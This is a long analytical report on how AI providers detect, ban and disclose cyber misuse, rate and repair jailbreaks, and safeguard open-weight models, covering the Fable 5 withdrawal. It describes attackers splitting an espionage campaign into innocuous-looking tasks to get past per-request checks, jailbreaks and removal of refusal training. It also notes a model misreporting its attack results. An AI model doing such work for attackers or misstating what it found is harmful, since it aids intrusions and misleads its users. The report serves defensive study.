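Deciding when to ban an account can be difficult. An immediate ban limits the damage, but the attackers then know they have been noticed, and they may have other accounts that the investigators haven't found yet.

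After the ban, the provider turns what it has learned into new detection rules. In 2025, for example, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. In response, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that kind of activity and shared technical indicators with partners. These are traces, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that other companies can search for in their own records.

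Sharing information about attackers can work very well. In October 2024, a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before the group had sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the others. The systems probably detected the group because it was using addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. The bans kept the group off Claude but didn't stop its campaign, and outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims.

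Providers can also notify victims, who may not yet know that anyone has broken in. If an attacker uses a hosted model to sort through stolen files, the provider may be the first outsider with evidence of the theft.

### Keeping enough data to see a pattern

A provider can't compare requests it has already deleted. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's 30-day storage rule for its Mythos-class models has overridden such agreements by default since 9 June 2026.

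By default, no Anthropic employee can read this data. When an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records every time they do. Anthropic deletes unflagged data after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep something. For both consumer and business products, it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If the system flags an innocent person's conversation by mistake, Anthropic may therefore keep it much longer than 30 days.

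Thirty days is also short compared with some attacks. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure. A 30-day window would never have covered the whole campaign, although an early flag would have preserved some of the evidence.

Many customers in regulated industries found it hard to accept even 30 days of data retention. OpenAI and Anthropic have since developed ways to look for patterns of misuse without their own staff reading the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed one in August, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced another in September.

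| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who looks into a flag | What the provider's staff see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The flagged conversation |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's own staff, if the customer chooses fully automated review | No conversations, under that option |
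| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The type and severity of the alert |

Anthropic's version works well when someone steals a bank's access key, because the bank wants to know and can easily check what its own staff were doing. It would work badly for a company that is a front for criminals, because the warning would go to the attackers. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible customers. OpenAI receives a signal it can act on, but it has to decide whether to impose a ban without reading anything. A customer who disputes the decision may have to hand over some of the private data.

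In September, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any retention until the new system was ready. Until then, by its own reasoning, it could not reliably detect misuse that those customers spread over several sessions.

### The ransomware seller

Anthropic traced the ransomware described in its August 2025 report to one seller in the United Kingdom, who had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January of that year. Buyers could buy the ransomware alone, a kit with a console for managing victims, or a separate tool for hiding programs from antivirus software. The seller said the products were for education and research while advertising them to criminals.

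Anthropic doesn't say how it noticed the seller, when it closed the account, or how many people bought the ransomware. It published the case about seven months after the first known advertisement. By then the seller had used Claude to develop basic file encryption into a much more complete product, with tools for delivering it and controlling infected machines. Closing the account could stop further development with Claude, but copies already sold would keep working.

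Anthropic then introduced new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware on its platform. Watching uploads is sensible because someone who uploads a finished program for repair never has to ask the model to write malware. Anthropic (2025) reports that it also alerted its partners.

Another case in the same report shows how quickly monitoring may need to catch misuse. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic so that staff can see broad patterns of use without reading every conversation. The developer's programs appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which might mean the malware was already in use, although malware authors also upload their own files to test them.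 A daily review would probably have come too late to stop that version, though it could have helped against the next one.

### The espionage campaign

The second case is larger, and Anthropic has published more about it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

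The group built a framework that gave Claude small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Claude's training and the real-time safeguards did not stop the operation at the start, but its sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. This is the clearest published example of monitoring catching what checks on individual requests had missed.

A ban couldn't undo what the group had done by then. It had broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, it had used Claude to search databases, extract data and sort the results by intelligence value. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

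Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers, began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier, and worked on better methods for investigating operations spread across many accounts.

The attackers wrote very little malware of their own and relied mostly on open-source security tools, so a rule against writing malware would not have covered most of the operation.

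Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic based the estimate on the volume and timing of requests, so it depends partly on what counts as work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude's share of the time was between 86% and 99%, but the person's few minutes included the decision to attack, which arguably mattered more than anything Claude did.

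Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. This may have slowed them as much as some of the safeguards did.

Anthropic first wrote in its announcement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company deserves credit for the correction, but the original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more, and outsiders can't check such figures without the logs.

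### Malware that an espionage group kept rebuilding

Anthropic published its latest collection of cases on 10 September 2026. The case most relevant to malware involves a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, many connected to Ukraine's government, armed forces or drone industry.

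The operation had malware for Windows, Android and iOS. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the malware on victims' computers and rebuilt it when they did. Normally, when antivirus companies learn to recognise a malicious program, somebody has to write a new one. Anthropic argues that automating this work shifts the burden back to the defenders.

Before Anthropic disrupted it, the operation had broken into at least three companies that run guest wifi in hotels and used their systems to direct guests to malware. It had also copied email from at least eight organisations and stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

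Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed this operator or how long the operator had been using Claude. It says it disrupted the activity in all the cyber cases in the report, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. It also published indicators that other companies can look for.

The missing dates matter because Anthropic had announced in August 2025 that it had new methods for detecting malware uploads and modifications. This operator was modifying malware with Claude, and Anthropic disrupted the operation in December 2025 at the earliest. The new methods may have caught the operator quickly or missed it for months. Anthropic could show which happened by publishing the time from the first malicious request to the first flag, and from that flag to the ban.

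Other attackers in the September report used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. In one series of thefts, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The provider sees this activity under a legitimate customer's name, and closing the account punishes the victim. A sudden change from the customer's normal behaviour is a better clue, but the provider needs a record of that behaviour to notice it.

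### What the number of bans can tell

Anthropic publishes the total number of accounts it bans every six months. The latest figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones are in the January edition.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
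| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold, but the total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason, so readers can't tell how many bans involved malware. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or a few operations that opened accounts in bulk.

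The share of successful appeals tripled, which suggests that the newer bans included more mistakes. At least 42,000 people or organisations that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 won their appeals. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some people open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

Even an exact count of malware bans would not show what share of the malware authors using its service a provider catches. A provider that bans 800 malware authors may have caught 80% of 1,000 or 1% of 80,000. The count could rise because the provider detects more of them or because more of them use its service.

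The case studies have a similar problem. Anthropic writes that the September cases were its most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. They are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen but a poor guide to how common each kind is. The cases are also least likely to include careful attackers who avoid drawing attention.

Banning accounts may not stop the people behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that resumed after an earlier disruption. The company also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware campaigns. It reported that more attackers seemed to be using several models.

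An attacker can also move to an open-weight model, which no provider monitors and which may comply far more often, as Oathout and colleagues found. A ban may still be worthwhile if the replacement is less capable or the attacker loses time, but a provider can't measure either effect after the attacker leaves.

### Checks from outside

Evidence of misuse can also come from outside a provider's own monitoring. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from the computers of attackers who had been using tools such as Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Such logs can include conversations that the providers never flagged, and they can show one attacker using several companies' models. However, they cover only attackers whose machines Talos observed, who may be the careless ones.

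Other companies can confirm parts of a case. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report on the Russian operator, Microsoft described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's account is good evidence that the attacks happened, but the claim that Claude helped with them still depends on Anthropic's records.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on the misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. Although Google competes with those companies, its analysts can find misuse that the companies themselves have missed or chosen not to publish.

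Outside investigators sometimes find misuse before a provider's systems catch it. In a case unrelated to malware, Anthropic received a tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner and removed an account that was producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic.

Such independent discoveries could also help estimate what share of misuse a provider detects. Suppose a security company finds evidence that 50 attackers used a provider's model, and privately gives the provider enough information to identify their accounts. If the provider had already banned 20 of them, its detection rate for attackers of that kind would be about 40%. This estimate would be too high if the attackers that outsiders find are also the easiest for the provider to catch, but it would still be a better measure of detection than a total of 11.4 million bans.

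## Rating and repairing a bypass found after release

Outsiders also find jailbreaks after a model's release, and may report them to the provider, tell a government or post them online. Many of these jailbreaks hardly matter. One might get a model to explain a malware sample, a request its classifier should have allowed anyway, while another unlocks exploits, ransomware and data theft together. Providers need to rate reports by severity so that they fix the dangerous jailbreaks without continually adding blocks for minor ones and annoying legitimate users.

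Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but are blocked as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. These categories are too coarse to show what to fix first. For example, a narrow jailbreak might produce an exploit for a program that nobody uses any more, or one for an unknown flaw in the email server software used by every hospital in a country.

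### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, CJS for short, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the job as well | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
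| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

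The score for capability gain, also called uplift, falls if only a few of the model's many answers work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick them out. Ease of weaponisation instead concerns experience with language models, so a jailbreak could be very hard to operate and still give a security expert something new.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as serious as a low one.

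Adding scores is a sensible way to build such a scale. Suppose each point stands for a factor of *k* in risk, and call the four scores *g*, *b*, *e* and *d*. Then:

*k*^(*g* + *b* + *e* + *d*) = *k*^*g* × *k*^*b* × *k*^*e* × *k*^*d*

Adding points on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying risks. Harm grows in roughly this way, since a technique that succeeds on ten times as many targets and reaches ten times as many attackers could do about a hundred times the damage. However, Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", and nobody has checked the scores against real attacks.

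A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Without this exception, a jailbreak that only gets a model to repeat textbook material would still score points for being widely known and easy to use.

Anthropic can raise the calculated level if the four scores seem to understate the danger, but can't lower it. It might raise the level when one particular output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough on its own, when no quick repair exists, or when combining the jailbreak with another unfixed fault makes it much worse.

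The ban on lowering the level is useful because the raters may work for the company whose model failed. But the raters also choose the four scores, so a company that wants a low rating can get one through those scores without adjusting the result. For example, a zero for capability gain ends the calculation immediately.

### Why the same finding can rate differently

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical case in which somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers.

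A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have given an attacker something extremely valuable and received a serious rating, assuming that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker would gain no capability.

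Security teams are used to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell got a 10 in 2021 and still has it, because CVSS measures what a flaw allows on an unpatched machine. CJS instead measures what a model adds to the attacker's existing tools, which is the right thing to measure when deciding what to do about the model. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and can become outdated within months.

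A competitor's new release can change a jailbreak's severity rating, as with Anthropic's categories of requests. If another company's model writes a certain exploit for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets the same exploit from Claude becomes less severe on this scale. Each rating may be correct, but if every provider reasons this way, none has much reason to fix such jailbreaks.

The scale is also better suited to rating jailbreaks that enable advanced attacks than those that enable ordinary malware. A top score for capability gain requires expert-level output or a big benefit to experts. A jailbreak that helps a beginner write conventional ransomware would therefore score lower, possibly zero if open-weight models can do the same. Yet Anthropic itself judged that the ransomware seller it banned in 2025 could not have built a working product without AI. A provider that mainly worries about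 malware should probably give more weight to what beginners gain.

A technique scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks once it is public. That is reasonable for judging danger, but a bounty based on the CJS level would pay researchers less for behaving responsibly. It would be better to calculate the reward as if the technique had leaked.

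The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from the AI security project 0DIN rates jailbreaks without measuring uplift (Thal, 2026). It measures how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illegal drugs and chemical threats. Each subject gets a score from 0 to 100, which feeds into an overall score from 0 to 10. The framework is easier to automate than CJS because nobody has to work out what other tools can do. But a model that repeated a recipe from a library book could score high on 0DIN's scale and zero on Anthropic's.

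### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026) writes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the system resembles CVSS and rates a jailbreak on three criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how little effort it takes to use.

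These correspond closely to capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation in Anthropic's draft. The clearest difference is that Ferreira's description has no separate heading for discoverability, although the Forum may count it under ease of deployment. Leaving discoverability out would have advantages, because the rating would not change if a secret technique leaked, and researchers would not lower their own scores by keeping quiet. The provider would then have to judge separately how urgent a repair is, since a public jailbreak leaves much less time than a secret one.

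Security teams already make this separation for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC helps an organisation decide whether to act at once or wait. Teams use these two systems to choose which flaws to repair first, because many flaws with high CVSS scores are never exploited.

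The Forum's proposal also has broader backing than Anthropic's draft, which named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners but not OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. If OpenAI and Anthropic rated jailbreaks the same way, a government could compare a report about Fable with one about Astra. But the Forum's members are still the companies whose models would receive the ratings.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

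On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of the researchers' report, though Anthropic doesn't explain how.

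At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, but had received only verbal evidence of it.

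There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities in Fable, and researchers had got past them within days. Narrow jailbreaks can also be broadened, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers had found with Fable before its release. Officials could not know over a weekend how far the Amazon technique could be broadened. They could restore access later, but attackers would keep any exploit they had already obtained.

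However, the directive was a strange response to a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable and the bypass. The directive also cut off Mythos 5, which trusted partners were using for defence, although the reported bypass was of Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic disagreed with the government that a narrow, potential jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

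Over the following two weeks, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers almost nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have made the model do, because a bypass first tried on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published the tests behind that conclusion or said how much help the weaker models received. A convincing test would apply the technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8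 can't.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of both the old and new safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

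### What a severity scale would have changed

The Amazon jailbreak would probably have rated 0 or 1 on the draft CJS scale, because weaker models could produce the same results. With an agreed scale, Anthropic could have given officials a rating they could check, and the dispute would have been about particular scores. But the scale would not have settled whether the technique could unlock something worse.

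Anthropic outlined the scale in the post that announced Fable's return, and made uplift the deciding factor. Uplift is a good measure of harm, and Anthropic had used it in its safeguards before this dispute. But it was also the company's main argument against the ban, so the scale can easily look self-serving. The more serious objection is that the company would be judging its own failures.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) makes that objection about AI companies in general. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. They write that companies grade jailbreaks by rules that outsiders often can't see, and have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood testing.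 They still support the CJS scale because a published standard at least lets other people check the grade. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics.

The US security think tank CNAS (2026) proposed on 26 June that the government do more of this work itself. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, test it on models across the industry and judge its severity. If officials had run such tests before 12 June, they could have seen for themselves that weaker models produced the same results. Under the proposal, the government would also rely less on tests by the company under investigation.

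### Repairing the bypass

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects that answers in the remaining cases may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

This figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. An attacker who reads about a repair will try something slightly different, so a provider also needs to test variants that were not in the classifier's training data. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts with the original technique but only 70% of attempts with new variants. An attacker who switches to the variants would succeed 30 times as often, while the published figure stayed at 99%. Anthropic hasn't reported a result for variants.

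The repair inconvenienced legitimate users because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. According to Anthropic, the reported technique had only given access to routine defensive work that the safety margin was meant to block, so stopping it had little direct benefit. The extra interruptions to programmers therefore served mainly to block a technique that somebody might later have extended to other work, and to get Fable back at all. Evidence that the technique could be extended would have made the case for the repair much stronger, but it would also have undermined Anthropic's argument against the ban.

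A provider has to retest a repaired model because a fix can miss variants of the bypass, block too much or create another weakness. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. It has also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff work alongside the government's testers.

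Outside groups can also test models after a repair. FAR.AI announced its results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) on 29 July, four weeks after Fable's return. It tested four leading models under the same conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It did not find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost is a useful measure because no safeguard is perfect, but an expensive jailbreak can be worth the money to a state or a large criminal group. Failing to find a universal jailbreak also does not rule one out. By 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were reporting that a universal jailbreak had got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

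Anthropic has said little about how quickly it will repair other jailbreaks. For the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But it gives no deadline for confirming a report or repairing less severe jailbreaks. The 18 days between the directive and the end of the controls are a poor guide to repair time, because they include negotiations with the government as well as engineering.

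Providers of hosted models can at least deliver a repair quickly. A software company's customers may take months to install a fixed version, but a new classifier on the model provider's own computers takes effect for every user as soon as the provider switches it on.

### Where to report a jailbreak

A provider can only repair jailbreaks it knows about, and researchers often have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the main companies' arrangements in August 2026:

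| Channel | Who can use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; publication after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Researchers whom the company accepts | A confidentiality agreement that can last indefinitely |
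| Google's buttons and forms inside its products | Users | No way to describe the method properly and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No guarantee of a reply |

Anthropic launched the cyber programme when Fable 5 returned, and runs it on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Researchers may also tell other companies whose models have the same weakness, which matters because one technique can work on several models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the programme markedly more transparent than usual, and suspect that Anthropic created it because of the pressure over Fable, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than biological ones.

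The main weakness of the cyber programme is that it doesn't pay researchers. Anthropic itself has warned that without well-paid legal channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. A researcher who spends weeks on a serious jailbreak and gets only thanks may also test a different company's product next time.

Paid bounties often come with strict confidentiality agreements. Some secrecy is necessary, since criminals could use a published jailbreak before the provider repairs it. But Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing even repaired ones without permission, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company about the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the prompts and harmful outputs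 secret while letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak is repaired or a fixed waiting period ends.

Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Anthropic trained a classifier against one technique in under three weeks, although the underlying weakness may take as much work as Google says. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A report of that kind should reach a human being, though this is one person's experience from more than a year ago.

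Researchers who look for jailbreaks also take a risk, because they have to send prompts that the usage policies forbid. Providers can't easily distinguish them from attackers by monitoring accounts. A provider that wants their help should promise in writing not to ban or sue people who follow its rules for testing, and should tell its enforcement staff about the promise.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member companies have already exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this helps, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how often companies use the arrangement.

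They would also like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and publish how long repairs take. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but companies can still choose not to respond.

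A clearinghouse would hold a dangerous collection of unrepaired jailbreaks, so it matters who runs it. The NSA, which CNAS wants to involve, has excellent security experts and access to classified intelligence. It also spies on foreign computer networks, so some researchers would wonder whether it might keep a useful jailbreak for itself. They may trust a civilian body such as CERT/CC more, especially if they live outside the United States.

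## Limiting harm that the provider cannot block

A provider can fix a hosted model for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) can't recall the copies or make people install a fix, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* pointed out in February.

Providers of hosted models also lose most of their control once malware exists. Stopping it is then up to the companies that run email services, app stores and office networks, and they rarely know whether a model helped write it.

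### Safeguards for open-weight models

Refusal training is the only one of a provider's usual safeguards that comes with a model's weights, and people can often reverse it easily. The UK AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort, even without reversing the training.

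One proposal is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried this with biology. Its multi-stage filter used fixed rules and classifiers to find and remove documents containing information used as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. The aim was a model that durably lacked this knowledge but kept its other capabilities.

Malware is much harder to filter out of training data, because ordinary software such as backup programs also encrypts files and copies data over a network. Removing every document about these functions would make the model a poor programming assistant. If the filter removed only the source code of known malware, the model could still work out much of how to write malware. A model that can search the web could also look up what the filter removed.

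*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering dual-use knowledge is hard to get right, but considers it safer than the protections developers can now add after the main training. Its experiments suggest that developers could restore the removed material fairly cheaply, which might help them make a separate version for vetted defenders. An attacker would still find this quite expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which filtering weakened larger language models more than smaller ones on the removed subject. This is only mildly encouraging, because the largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

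Developers can also try to train a finished model so that later training can't easily remove its refusals. *TamperBench* (2026) systematically stress-tested such defences and found that they largely failed. It also compared models before and after their developers' final stage of training, which seemed to make a model easier to tamper with in one family and harder in another. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for Llama 3 also holds for Qwen3.

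The durability of these protections should be judged by how hard they are to remove. Expressing it in months would be misleading, because once one person has removed them and shared the modified model, everyone else can download it. Filtering the training data should protect for longer than refusal training because an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, but the best evidence for this comes from biology and may not carry over to code.

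### Testing, delaying and withholding release

A developer can't correct a published model, so it has to test the model before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and open-weight models from other companies did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

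The comparison with other open-weight models is the most useful part of this test because it estimates how much a release would add to what people can already download. A good test of malware risk would include the same comparison and account for attackers' ability to remove the model's refusals.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The government testers UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 28.5 for the best US models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary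 code, while the best US models did so in an average of 20.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real network a failed run might set off an alarm.

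The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Moonshot published the weights anyway, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The assessment gave defenders a few days' notice, but pre-release testing can do little more unless a developer is willing to change or postpone a release.

The clearest case for delay is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About four months later, in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits without human help.

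In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and benefits from this comparison, but the result is consistent with what government testers found for other Chinese open-weight models.

How much time a developer gains by withholding weights depends on its competitors. If one developer withholds a model for 12 months but another publishes an equally capable one after five, attackers can get that capability after five months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that the lag between two releases differs from the time attackers take to switch to the new model, and from the time until anyone uses it in a real attack or defence. A five-month lag could therefore delay a disorganised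 criminal group for more than five months, and a state that steals the weights for less.

### Rules at hosting services

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which can remove models they host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removing a model won't stop anyone who already has a copy or knows where to find another.

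Sites that host models would have trouble checking all of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. A sensible rule would focus on models advertised for crime and on modified copies of the few most capable models.

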